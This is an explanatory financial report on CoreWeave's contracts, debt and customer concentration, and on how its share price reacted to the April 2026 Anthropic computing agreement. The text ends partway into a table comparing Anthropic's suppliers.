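# CoreWeave's share price and customer concentration after the April 2026 Anthropic agreement

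## How CoreWeave is paid and how its dependence on customers is measured

CoreWeave is an American company that rents out computing capacity for artificial intelligence. It buys graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models), installs them in data centres that it mostly leases, and charges other companies to use them. The press calls such AI cloud providers "neoclouds". CoreWeave began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner called Atlantic Crypto (Fortune, 2025) and listed on the Nasdaq in March 2025 at $40 a share. Its revenue grew from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and it lost money in each of those years.

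CoreWeave's customers are few and very large. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are AI laboratories, which develop large AI models. Others, such as Microsoft and Meta, are hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and internet companies, which also build their own data centres. On 10 April 2026 CoreWeave announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic, and its shares closed almost 11% higher that day. Whether another large customer makes CoreWeave safer depends on how its contracts work and how one counts its customers.

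### From signature to repayment

CoreWeave mostly builds to order. A customer signs a master services agreement, which sets the general terms, and then order forms under it, each for a specified amount of capacity over a fixed term. At the end of 2025 these commitments averaged about five years. Customers usually pay part of the contract's value up front. Lockwood, drawing on CoreWeave's listing documents, puts this share at 15% to 25%.

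Once it has a customer contract, CoreWeave places it in a separate subsidiary, which takes out a contract-backed loan (which CoreWeave calls a "delayed draw term loan"). The lenders agree to lend up to a maximum sum, and the subsidiary draws on it in stages as it buys equipment. The loan covers only part of the purchase price. As security, the lenders take the subsidiary's shares and nearly everything it owns, including its claim on the customer's payments, and the parent company guarantees the debt. One such loan, signed in July 2025, allowed CoreWeave to draw up to $2.6 billion until July 2026. Repayment runs in monthly instalments from April 2026 to August 2030, starting before the drawing period ends.

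The chips then need a building with enough electricity, and landlords want longer commitments than customers give. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had signed leases that had not yet begun, with terms of five to seventeen years and payments totaling $38.5 billion.

The customer's term starts on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the agreed capacity. The customer then pays monthly, with the prepayment credited as the contract specifies, and CoreWeave records the revenue evenly over the term.

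Customer payments pass through restricted accounts before reaching CoreWeave's general account, in an order of priority that lenders call a waterfall. Operating expenses and administrative fees are paid first, then scheduled interest and principal. Whatever remains goes to the parent company every month or quarter, provided that the borrower has met its financial conditions and is not in default. For an August 2026 loan, one condition is that cash flow must be at least 1.35 times debt payments, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). A late customer payment is therefore likely to affect the parent before the lenders, because the parent's surplus stops first.

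If all goes well, the customer's fees pay off the loan and CoreWeave keeps the chips free of debt. Their value by then is uncertain. CoreWeave spreads their cost over six years in its accounts, so it assumes they will have at least a year of useful life after a typical five-year contract ends.

### Take-or-pay, and the months before the first fee

Nearly all of these contracts are take-or-pay. CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, the document that accompanied its share offering, uses the term to mean that a customer commits to pay for a minimum amount of service even if it doesn't use it all. An AI laboratory that reserves ten thousand GPUs and leaves half of them idle still owes the full fee.

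Committed contracts brought in 98% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, up from 88% in 2023. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports the same 98% share for the quarter to September 2026, citing the company's quarterly filing. The rest comes from customers who rent by the hour. This split follows from how CoreWeave raises money. Lenders will advance billions against a signed five-year commitment, but hourly customers could leave as soon as a competitor offers a newer chip or a lower price. Large buyers also have reason to commit, because training a big model takes thousands of GPUs working together for weeks, and they can't count on finding that many at short notice.

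The protection has limits. The customer owes the fee only for capacity that CoreWeave has delivered, and can claim credits if the service is unavailable too often. It may also be entitled to a refund if CoreWeave seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. The protection also depends on the customer being able to pay.

CoreWeave typically begins recording rent and depreciation on each contract one to two months before revenue, because it has to take over the space, then install and test the equipment, before the customer starts paying. If the equipment costs $3.6 billion and is depreciated over six years, depreciation is $50 million a month, so a two-month gap produces $100 million of expense, plus rent, before any revenue.

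This hardly matters over five years, but a company that more than doubles in size every year always has a large block of new capacity in the gap, so its margins tend to look worst when it is growing fastest. This is one reason CoreWeave made an operating loss of $46 million in 2025. Another was share-based pay of $630 million. After net interest of $1.2 billion, its net loss for the year was also about $1.2 billion.

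Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that a late data centre had delayed some of CoreWeave's revenue. The customer agreed to move both the delivery schedule and the end date, so the contract kept its full value. Another customer might not have agreed to those changes.

### Three sizes for the same customer

CoreWeave has far more contracted business than it has yet earned, and it reports the unearned part in two ways. Remaining performance obligations, the accounting measure, are the price of services that customers have committed to buy and CoreWeave has not yet delivered, less an allowance for anything that might reduce that price, such as service credits and late delivery. Revenue backlog is the company's own, broader measure, which CoreWeave (2025) defined in its third-quarter 2025 results as remaining performance obligations plus other amounts it estimates it will earn under committed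 contracts, all subject to delivering the capacity and keeping it available. The backlog was $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, of which $60.7 billion was remaining performance obligations.

CoreWeave had not yet earned any of the $60.7 billion. It expected to earn 43% within two years, another 38% in the two years after that, and the rest by the end of the seventh year. Gerut (2026) reports in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* that the backlog had reached $104 billion by the middle of 2026, against quarterly revenue of $2.58 billion. At that rate, CoreWeave would take about ten years to earn the backlog, but the contracts last only about five. To earn it in that time, CoreWeave would have to bring a great deal more capacity online.

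Press releases often use a third figure, the "up to" value, which is the most a customer might pay if CoreWeave delivers everything on time and the contract runs its full term. The three figures can differ widely for the same customer. OpenAI's first contract, signed in March 2025, was worth up to $11.9 billion through October 2030, according to a passage of the annual report reproduced in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*. In its results for that quarter, CoreWeave (2025) reported that the contract made up $11.2 billion of its $25.9 billion backlog, or more than two-fifths. Yet OpenAI supplied less than a tenth of revenue in 2025, because CoreWeave had yet to deliver most of the capacity.

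(The same results show how much the choice of measure matters. The backlog consisted of $14.7 billion of remaining performance obligations and $11.2 billion of "other amounts", which is exactly what the OpenAI deal had added. It looks as though none of the contract counted towards remaining performance obligations at first.)

An established customer can instead account for a larger share of revenue than of the backlog. Microsoft supplied 67% of revenue in 2025, but no customer made up more than 35% of the backlog at the end of that year. Revenue is the better guide to which customers are funding CoreWeave's current loan payments, while the backlog is more useful for judging its dependence in 2029, if discounted for capacity CoreWeave has not yet built.

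### Letters and the concentration index

Customer concentration is the degree to which a company's revenue or backlog comes from a few customers. American accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that accounts for 10% or more of its revenue, but the company doesn't have to name that customer. CoreWeave publishes a table that labels customers A to D, gives each one's percentage of revenue, and marks any share under 10% with an asterisk.

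CoreWeave warns beneath the table that the letters may stand for different customers than in an earlier period, so a falling percentage beside "Customer A" need not mean that any one company bought less. For this reason, Sean declined to treat the Customer A of September 2025 and the Customer A of September 2026 as the same buyer. Unless a customer is identified elsewhere, any name attached to a letter is an inference. CoreWeave's 2025 annual report identified Microsoft as its top customer and gave its share of revenue, which establishes that Microsoft was Customer A that year.

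To put the whole customer list into one number, economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or concentration index for short. Take each customer's share of revenue, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index ranges from close to 0, for a company with thousands of tiny customers, to 1, for a company with a single customer. Squaring each customer's share of revenue gives large customers more weight. A hypothetical company whose three customers supply 60%, 30% and 10% of its revenue scores 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized customers that would produce the same score, which is about 2.2 in this example.

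If a fourth customer arrives and the other three keep buying as much as before, the effect depends on how much the new customer buys.

| Share of revenue | Before | Newcomer buys as much as the other three together | Newcomer buys twice as much as the other three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Second customer | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Third customer | 10% | 5% | 3.3% |
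| Newcomer | none | 50% | 66.7% |
| Concentration index | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

A new customer reduces existing customers' share of revenue, but if it is large enough, the company comes to depend on it instead. Even in the middle case, where the index falls, the new customer accounts for half of all revenue.

Because of the 10% rule, outsiders can't calculate the index exactly, and any single published figure relies on an assumption about the customers below 10%. If a company discloses one customer at 40% and no others, the index is at least 0.16. The remaining 60% could come from hundreds of small buyers, which would add almost nothing, or from several customers just under 10% each, which would bring the total to nearly 0.22.

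### What concentration can cost

The most obvious harm from relying on a few customers is the loss of one. Take-or-pay terms prevent a solvent customer from leaving mid-contract but not from leaving when the contract expires, and CoreWeave warns that its customers may build their own infrastructure or switch to a competitor. CoreWeave would then have to find another customer for the chips while still paying rent on the building. A customer's insolvency could leave it in the same position sooner. *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated* quotes a risk passage in which CoreWeave names OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta as customers that might fail to pay and adds that having so few customers heightens the risk.

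A large customer can also hurt a supplier without leaving, because it knows how much the supplier would lose if it left and can use that when negotiating prices, deadlines and specifications. CoreWeave says that customers may put "considerable pressure on us to meet tight development and capacity availability schedules", and that serving them may divert resources from other projects. It also says that all its GPUs come from Nvidia because of obligations in its current customer contracts.

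Customer concentration can also raise CoreWeave's borrowing costs. By Lockwood's count, the company owed about $35.1 billion in June 2026, with about $7.5 billion due within a year, and it continually needs new loans. Repayment of a contract-backed loan depends largely on the customers who signed the contracts. If lenders come to doubt a customer whose contracts back much of the debt, they will charge more interest on the next loan.

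Having more customers does not necessarily make CoreWeave's debt cheaper. Lenders evidently care who the customers are and how long they have signed for, and the concentration index measures neither. The loan of August 2026 was backed by contracts with customers in AI, finance and technology, yet it cost 5.5 percentage points over the benchmark rate. In March, an investment-grade loan (one with a rating that signals a low risk of default) had cost CoreWeave 2.25 points over the benchmark. On $2.6 billion, fully drawn, the difference comes to about $85 million a year. The Energy Mag points to the length of the August contracts, which averaged about three years, while the loan runs for five. The lenders therefore depend on the customers renewing or on CoreWeave finding others on similar terms. The March loan was backed by stronger contracts.

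## The share price on 10 April 2026

CoreWeave announced its agreement with Anthropic before trading opened in New York on Friday 10 April. CoreWeave (2026) said that new computing capacity would come online in phases from later that year and that the agreement might expand, but did not give a price for it. CoreWeave's shares closed $10 higher that day.

### The day's trading

Published figures for the day's rise range from 4% to more than 13%, mostly because reporters filed at different times. All are relative to Thursday's close of $92.

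| Time in New York | Share price | Gain since Thursday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Before the opening | about $96 | about 4% |
| Opening, 9:30 a.m. | $93.44 | 1.57% |
| Day's high, by 11:00 a.m. | $105.90 | 15.11% |
| 11:24 a.m. | about $105 | about 14% |
| Later in the session | $103.20 | 12.17% |
| Close, 4:00 p.m. | $102.00 | 10.87% |

Reuters first reported that CoreWeave's shares were up about 4% in early trading (Sophia, 2026, *CoreWeave strikes AI cloud deal with Anthropic, shares rise*). A later version of the report put the gain at more than 13% (Sophia, 2026, *CoreWeave strikes AI cloud deal with Anthropic, shares surge*). The figure of "more than 12%" is also an intraday gain, from an afternoon report written when the shares stood near $103 (Moadel, 2026, *CoreWeave Rockets 12% on Anthropic Deal*). The shares closed 3.7% below the day's high.

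The shares opened $1.44 higher and made the rest of their $10 gain during the session. Moadel puts the heaviest trading at about 10:30, when more than 4.4 million shares changed hands in fifteen minutes. This delay is a little odd, since the news was already out and traders who thought it justified an 11% rise could have bid that much at the opening. They may have been waiting for an indication of the contract's size. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, called it a "multibillion-dollar contract" on Bloomberg Television that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). Some of the buying may also have had little to do with Anthropic.

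The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, April 10* (2026) reported that 78.7 million CoreWeave shares were traded that day, against a three-month average of 27.1 million. That is about 15% of all the company's shares. The wider market barely moved. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.10%, and the Nasdaq Composite rose 0.35%.

### A stock that was already rising

CoreWeave's shares had fallen a long way before they rose. Digrin's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock (CRWV)* shows the month-end price dropping from $163 in June 2025 to $72 in December. On 27 February 2026, the day after CoreWeave reported its 2025 results, the shares fell 18.5%. Stoculator's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock (CRWV) NASDAQ*, which gives daily prices, lists the lowest close of the spring as $69.15, on 30 March.

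Seven trading days later the price was $92, a third higher, and the two companies had not yet announced the Anthropic agreement. Stocktwits' *CRWV Stock Slips Pre-Market Even As Macquarie Flags 40% Upside* (2026) reports that CoreWeave gained 24% in the week of the announcement, its best week since January. Almost half of that gain came before Friday.

CoreWeave announced a $21 billion contract with Meta on Thursday 9 April. Its shares rose 3.49% that day, while the S&P 500 gained 0.61%, according to *Stock Market Today, April 9* (Kohn-Lindquist, 2026). The shares traded between $84.81 and $94.96 during the day. Some investors may not have reacted to the Meta contract until Friday, in which case it accounts for part of that day's rise.

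That week CoreWeave also sold $1.75 billion of ordinary bonds and $3.5 billion of convertible notes, which are bonds that the holder can exchange for shares under certain conditions. The exchange price was $119.60, 30% above Thursday's close (CoreWeave, 2026). News of a convertible sale often lowers a company's share price, because the notes may lead to more shares and their buyers commonly sell the stock short (borrow shares and sell them) to protect themselves. That pressure eases once the sale is over.

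This sale could also have pushed the price up directly. CoreWeave spent $430.5 million of the proceeds on "capped calls", options that offset some of the dilution if holders turn their notes into shares. The banks that sold these options expected to hedge by buying CoreWeave's shares or related derivatives when the notes were priced or shortly afterwards, and CoreWeave warned that this "could increase" the share price. The terms refer to Thursday's close, so the banks could well have bought on Friday. The options cover about 29 million shares, more than a third of Friday's volume. The banks would normally buy only a fraction of that number, and short sales by the noteholders would push the price down, so the net effect could have been small. Still, the hedging is one possible reason the shares climbed all morning on news that was already public.

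### The abnormal return

To separate a company's own news from the movement of the market, economists calculate an abnormal return, which is the actual return minus the return they would have expected that day:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

Here R is the share's return and M is the market's. α is the share's average daily drift, which is close to zero, and β measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market. A share with a β of 2 tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%.

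CoreWeave's abnormal return on 10 April was 10.87 − (−0.10) = 10.97%, using the S&P 500 as the market, an α of 0 and a β of 1. With a β of 2, it was 11.07%. Using the Nasdaq Composite, it was 10.52% with a β of 1 and 10.17% with a β of 2. These estimates differ by less than one percentage point because both indexes moved little that day. Thursday's abnormal return was 2.88%, using the S&P 500 and a β of 1.

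Adjusting for either index does not remove the effect of news that affected all AI cloud providers, whose shares can move sharply when the S&P 500 barely moves. Nebius, a Dutch competitor, rose 9% on 9 April, according to Fusion Media's *CoreWeave Inc (CRWV)* (2026), a page of market data. A stricter calculation would subtract the average return of other AI cloud providers on 10 April.

An 11% move is less remarkable for CoreWeave than for most shares. TickerLeague's *CoreWeave (CRWV)* covers 287 trading days from the listing to 20 May 2026 and reports a standard deviation of 7.28% in daily returns, meaning that they typically differed from their average by about that much. The price moved by more than 3% on six days out of ten. The abnormal return of 10.97% on 10 April was 1.5 standard deviations, below the threshold of about two that researchers usually require to call a move statistically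 significant.

TickerLeague ranks the 10.87% gain as the eighteenth-largest since the listing. The shares fell by more than that on ten other days, so they moved by at least 10.87% on 28 days out of 287, or roughly one in ten. They were later up 21.9% during trading on 30 July (Hupp, 2026, *CoreWeave (NASDAQ:CRWV) Trading 21.9% Higher*) and 11.7% on 8 September (Walen, 2026, *CoreWeave (NASDAQ:CRWV) Shares Up 11.7%*).

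The test result depends on the comparison period. TickerLeague's figure includes the first weeks after the listing, when the shares once rose 42% in a day. Stoculator's prices for the 23 trading days before 10 April give a standard deviation of only about 5.1%, which puts the rise at 2.2 standard deviations, just over the usual threshold. Extending the period back to 2 February, using the earlier prices in Fund Library's *CoreWeave Inc. (CRWV : NSD)*, adds a 20.5% gain and the 18.5% fall, and lowers the result to 1.7. The timing and the volume make it very likely that the Anthropic news had some effect, but the statistics can't show how much of the 11% rise it caused, since this stock could have moved by several per cent that Friday anyway.

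### $5 billion of market value against $1.7 billion of margin

Fund Library lists 525.7 million CoreWeave shares, so a gain of $10 per share adds about $5.3 billion to the company's market value. Fusion Media's market value figure implies about 508 million shares and a gain of $5.1 billion. Neither share count comes from a company filing, but the two are close enough for this estimate.

The contract looks small beside that. CoreWeave and Anthropic did not disclose its value, but it will reportedly bring in $6.8 billion of revenue. If CoreWeave's contribution margin is near 25%, it would keep about $1.7 billion after the direct costs of serving the contract but before interest and overheads. That money would arrive over several years. If it came in equal parts over five years, it would be worth about $1.3 billion in April 2026, discounted at the 9.75% interest rate on CoreWeave's new bonds.

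The contract alone would justify a gain of $5.3 billion only if CoreWeave kept 77% of the reported revenue, or if the contract brought in about $21 billion, three times the reported figure. Keeping 77% is not credible for a business that buys expensive chips with borrowed money. Intrator's description of the contract as "multibillion-dollar" is compatible with $21 billion, but nothing in the announcement supports that figure.

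The rise in CoreWeave's market value is easier to explain over Thursday and Friday together. The shares gained $13.10 over the two days, which added $6.9 billion to the company's value. That is about a quarter of the $27.8 billion of revenue from the two contracts. The match is partly luck, since the calculation ignores interest and the years before the revenue arrives. But it makes Friday's rise look less excessive, and it suggests that investors were slow to give CoreWeave credit for Meta's contract while they worried about the new debt.

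Investors may also have been paying for things the contract didn't contain, such as a larger contract later. Anthropic badly needed computing capacity. Moadel reports that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. If Anthropic's purchases from CoreWeave eventually tripled, the margin on them would roughly equal Friday's gain. However, Anthropic was also going to use Google's chips on a very large scale from 2027 and was considering designing its own, so CoreWeave could not count on the additional business.

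The agreement was also evidence of demand. CoreWeave said that nine of the ten leading providers of AI models now used its platform, and Anthropic, which had other suppliers to choose from, had just joined them. Demand matters beyond this one contract because CoreWeave must eventually renew or replace all its current contracts. Its backlog was about $88 billion after the Meta contract. If investors came to expect CoreWeave to keep about four more cents of each dollar in that backlog, that would account for the $3.6 billion of Friday's gain that the Anthropic contract doesn't explain.

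Lower customer risk is easier to see in bond prices than in share prices, because shares also rise when investors expect faster growth at greater risk. Bondholders receive only interest and principal however fast CoreWeave grows, so they care mainly about whether it can pay. The new 9.75% bonds, sold at face value, rose to 101.88% of face value in early trading, according to Rallies' *CoreWeave Lands Multibillion Anthropic AI Deal, Issues $1.75B Bonds and $3.5B Notes*. Later that month CoreWeave sold another $1 billion of the same bonds at 102% (CoreWeave, 2026). At that price a buyer earns about 9.3% a year instead of 9.75%.

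That is a modest improvement, and it is partly due to Meta's contract. It could still be valuable to CoreWeave, which planned to spend $30 billion to $35 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. Half a percentage point of interest on $30 billion of debt is $150 million a year. But 9.3% is still a high rate, and lenders would probably not have asked for it if they thought Anthropic had solved CoreWeave's dependence on a few customers.

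Finally, some people buy a share because it is going up. Khan points out in *Should You Chase the Rally in CoreWeave Stock* that Friday's rise took the price above its average for the previous 200 days, which many traders treat as a signal to buy. Kumaresan (2026) reports in *CRWV Stock On Track For A Two-Week Winning Streak* that by 8:30 that morning the mood on Stocktwits, a message board for small investors, had gone from "bullish" to "extremely bullish". The following Monday the shares gained another 8.1%, adding $4.3 billion to CoreWeave's market value, nearly as much as Friday's rise had. The main fresh news about the company was that analysts had become more optimistic.

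### What the analysts wrote

On 10 April, the investment bank Evercore ISI repeated its "Outperform" rating and $120 price target, according to Khan. Fusion Media lists the same target for the day before, so the Anthropic contract had not changed it. Khan also reports an Evercore estimate of nearly $88 billion for the backlog including both new deals. However, the $66.8 billion backlog from the end of 2025 and Meta's $21 billion already add up to $87.8 billion, which leaves nothing for Anthropic. Khan welcomes the agreement for reducing CoreWeave's "outsized reliance" on Meta, though Microsoft supplied two-thirds of revenue in 2025.

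Analysts changed their views more over the weekend and on Monday. On Sunday Macquarie, an Australian bank, upgraded the shares to "Outperform" and raised its price target from $90 to $125. It predicted that CoreWeave would become "a structural player into the next decade" instead of a stopgap, according to Stocktwits. However, Macquarie singled out the supply agreements with Meta and OpenAI, not the Anthropic agreement.

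Bank of America gave Anthropic more of the credit. According to the Miami Herald's *Bank of America revamps Nvidia-backed CoreWeave and Nebius stocks*, the bank's analyst Tal Liani wrote that the agreement "enhances CoreWeave's customer diversification", and the bank thought the announcement suggested a sizeable contract that might expand. Liani raised his price target from $100 to $120. He also raised his forecast of revenue growth by eight percentage points for 2027 and three for 2028, citing both Meta and Anthropic. If 2026 revenue is $12.5 billion, the midpoint of CoreWeave's own forecast, these changes add about $1 billion of revenue in 2027 and $2.2 billion in 2028, rather less than the excitement might suggest.

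The research firm Morningstar kept its estimate of the shares' fair value at $97, $5 below Friday's close, according to the website Parameter. Two days before the announcement, Bernstein, a research firm that recommended selling, had a target of $56, while the bank Citizens had one of $180. This threefold difference reflects very different expectations for CoreWeave's future, and a $10 move is small by comparison. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ:CRWV) Shares Climb 1.7% on Analyst Upgrade* (Johansen, 2026) reports that six months later, on 20 October, the shares traded at $62.13, even after rising 1.7% that day on an upgrade from Bernstein. Of the earlier estimates, Bernstein's $56 target was the closest to that price.

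### Other contracts, and Akamai's

CoreWeave's shares have not risen in proportion to the size of its contracts. They gained 11.70% when it announced its first big contract with Meta, worth $14.2 billion, on 30 September 2025. The second Meta contract was about 50% larger, but the shares rose only 3.49%. In mid-April 2026 CoreWeave announced a contract with Jane Street, a trading firm, and the shares rose 1.3% on 15 April and 0.7% on 16 April. The gains did not always last, and the price fell from $137 at the end of September 2025 to $72 three months later.

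A further comparison is Akamai, a company best known for delivering web content quickly. On 24 September 2026 it announced that Anthropic would buy $11.6 billion of cloud services over seven years. Its shares jumped more than 20% (Riley, 2026, *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal*), but this was in after-hours trading, when few people buy and sell. By the next morning the gain was down to 15%, at $127.49 (Moadel, 2026, *Akamai Surges 15% on $11.6B Anthropic Cloud Deal*). CoreWeave's shares rose 1% that morning, so its investors don't seem to have seen the contract as lost business.

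Akamai's percentage gain is larger than CoreWeave's mainly because Akamai is smaller. Akamai gave Anthropic a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic* (2026) puts the full 5% stake at about 7.7 million shares. That implies about 154 million shares in total, worth about $17 billion before the news. CoreWeave was worth about $48 billion just before its own announcement. Comparing the money shareholders gained with the revenue the customer promised is more useful than comparing percentages.

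| Supplier and customer | Contract revenue | Market value gained | Gain per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave and Meta, 9 April 2026 | $21 billion | $1.6 billion | 8 cents |
| CoreWeave and Anthropic, 10 April 2026 | $6.8 billion (reported) | $5.3 billion | 77 cents |
| CoreWeave, both days together | $27.8 billion | $6.9 billion | 25 cents |
| Akamai and Anthropic, morning of 25 September 2026 | $11.6 billion | $2.6 billion | 22 cents |

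At Akamai's rate of 22 cents per dollar of contracted revenue, CoreWeave's Anthropic contract would have added about $1.5 billion to its market value. That is close to the $1.7 billion margin, and it again leaves most of Friday's gain to other causes. Akamai, however, will supply general-purpose processors instead of GPUs. *Akamai's 11.6 billion dollar Anthropic deal ties cloud revenue* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains that the company must also spend about $5.5 billion on equipment and doesn't expect to begin service until late 2027. The warrant also costs Akamai's shareholders something. These differences should make a dollar of Akamai's contracted revenue worth somewhat less, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between 22 cents and 77.

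Akamai's earlier experience may help to explain the difference. In May 2026 it disclosed a $1.8 billion contract with an unnamed AI laboratory, and its shares rose more than 26% in late trading, Riley reports. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic the next day. If Akamai was worth at least $7 billion at the time, its market value rose by more than the contract's entire revenue. Akamai released quarterly results at the same time, so the contract may not explain the whole rise. Still, the September contract was six times as large and moved Akamai's shares less, just as Meta's second contract moved CoreWeave's shares less than its first. Share prices seem to rise most when a big AI buyer first commits to a supplier, and Anthropic was a new customer for CoreWeave on 10 April.

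## What Anthropic agreed to buy

CoreWeave has published the value of its contracts with OpenAI and Meta, but not of its contract with Anthropic. Most of what outsiders know about that contract comes from a short press release and a television interview. Anthropic disclosed much more about its other suppliers in the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

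### The published terms

CoreWeave announced a "multi-year" agreement for Anthropic to develop and run its Claude AI models on CoreWeave's platform. The first capacity would arrive later in 2026, and more would follow in phases. Bloomberg Law reported that Intrator called it a "multibillion-dollar contract" on Bloomberg Television that day and said Anthropic would get several kinds of Nvidia chip in data centres in the United States.

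CoreWeave also said that Anthropic would run work "at production scale". This probably means mostly inference, which is running finished models for paying users, rather than training new ones. The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal* (2026) interprets the agreement this way and reports that Anthropic trains its models mainly on Amazon's chips. A mix of Nvidia chips would suit inference, since older chips can often still run a finished model. But the announcement also covers developing Claude, so Anthropic may train on some of this capacity.

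The companies did not disclose the price, length, number of chips, exact chip models or sites. They also did not say whether Anthropic paid anything in advance, whether it must pay for capacity it leaves idle, or how it can end the contract. These last three terms matter most for CoreWeave's risk. The contract is probably take-or-pay, since nearly all of CoreWeave's revenue comes from such contracts, but neither company said so in April.

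### The $6.8 billion figure

Coverage of the contract most often values it at $6.8 billion, but the origin of that figure is unclear. Enterprise DNA's *CoreWeave Signs $6.8B Deal to Power Anthropic's Claude* (2026) credits CNBC. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a July 2026 newsletter article by Cape Fear Advisors, credits Forbes and CoreWeave's press release, but the press release contains no price. Tech Jacks Solutions attributes the figure to "trade coverage" and warns that no primary source confirms it. None of the three identifies a person or document as the original source.

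Both companies declined to give Bloomberg precise financial terms. Enterprise DNA also writes that Anthropic will use Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest design, although the companies had not disclosed the chip models. Since the chip claim is a guess, the article's account of the financial terms may be one too.

CoreWeave's backlog is consistent with an Anthropic contract of $6.8 billion, but also with one twice as large. The backlog grew from $66.8 billion at the end of 2025 to $104 billion in the middle of 2026. CoreWeave subtracts revenue from the backlog as it earns it, so new contracts in those six months must have totaled more than $37 billion. Meta's April contract accounts for $21 billion of that, which leaves at least $16 billion for all other customers.

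CoreWeave's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, don't settle the matter. Cape Fear Advisors searched the company's 2026 filings in July and found no mention of Anthropic. By then, one quarterly report had come due since the announcement. American companies generally don't have to file ordinary business contracts unless they substantially depend on them. The omission suggests that CoreWeave did not consider itself substantially dependent on Anthropic, which is compatible with a contract of $6.8 billion. The SEC sometimes questions companies about such decisions. In May its staff asked SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, whether it had considered filing its own computing contract with Anthropic, but that contract was worth $1.25 billion a month.

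So $6.8 billion is a plausible guess at the contract's size, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the contract runs for five years, the average for CoreWeave's contracts, it would bring in $1.36 billion a year, or about $113 million a month. The Next Web puts CoreWeave's fleet at more than 250,000 GPUs, and the company's 2025 revenue was $5.1 billion. At that revenue per GPU, Anthropic would be renting about 66,000 GPUs. The true number is probably lower, because newer chips rent for more and CoreWeave did not have its whole fleet running for all of 2025.

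### Expansion and delivery

Neither company appears to have announced an expansion by late November 2026, although Anthropic kept buying elsewhere. Stanciuc's (2026) *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* reports that Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion contract in August with Volta, a newly launched cloud start-up. The Akamai contract followed in September, and it could grow by another $9 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic*.

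This may be because CoreWeave had little capacity left to sell, rather than because Anthropic preferred other suppliers. Intrator was describing CoreWeave's capacity as "sold out" by the summer. Akamai's contract is also for general-purpose processors, which are not CoreWeave's main business.

Outsiders can't easily confirm delivery. CoreWeave promised the first capacity "later this year", which gives it until the end of December. Outsiders also can't tell from Anthropic's spending whether that capacity has arrived, because CoreWeave's fees are too small a share of the total. At full delivery the fees would be about $340 million a quarter, or about 3% of Anthropic's $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and they would be lower in the first phase.

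Anthropic had a use for the chips. nickpatience, writing on Substack in November, cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. Because Anthropic is so short of capacity, it is unlikely to turn chips away when they are ready, so any delay would more probably come from CoreWeave. Under CoreWeave's usual terms, Anthropic would owe nothing for capacity that CoreWeave had not yet delivered.

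### Nine of the ten leading providers

CoreWeave said that, with Anthropic, nine of the ten leading AI model providers now used its platform. Its announcement did not list the ten or explain the ranking. SiliconANGLE (2026) places OpenAI in the group. The Next Web names Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere, IBM and Nvidia as customers, which makes eight with Anthropic, though not everyone would put all of these in a top ten. Enterprise DNA includes Google DeepMind. The claim is believable because few companies build large models and most of them struggle to find enough chips, but outsiders can't verify it.

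It also counts each company once, however much capacity that company rents. CoreWeave raised the count from eight to nine on 10 April, months before Anthropic's first capacity under the agreement was due. According to The Next Web, Microsoft passes some of the capacity it rents from CoreWeave on to other companies, so the same chips could in principle add two companies to the count.

CoreWeave can have many well-known customers and still depend heavily on one of them. In 2025 Microsoft accounted for 67% of revenue, which alone put CoreWeave's concentration index at 0.45 or more. Nine customers of equal size would give an index of 0.11.

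The claim is better evidence of CoreWeave's technical reputation. Companies that train and serve large models are demanding buyers, and most of them seem to have found the service good enough to pay for. But if nine of the ten are already customers, CoreWeave has only one left to win, so to diversify further it must sell to smaller model developers or companies in other industries, or sell more to the customers that buy the least.

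### CoreWeave among Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it twice in the next fifteen days. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the 2 November amendment put the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

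*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Google and Amazon, and a smaller minimum for Microsoft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that contracts signed between May and October give Anthropic access to up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX capacity. The table compares these with the smaller contracts. The CoreWeave row uses the reported $6.8 billion and an assumed five-year term.

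| Supplier | Contract value | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | about $37 billion at full delivery |
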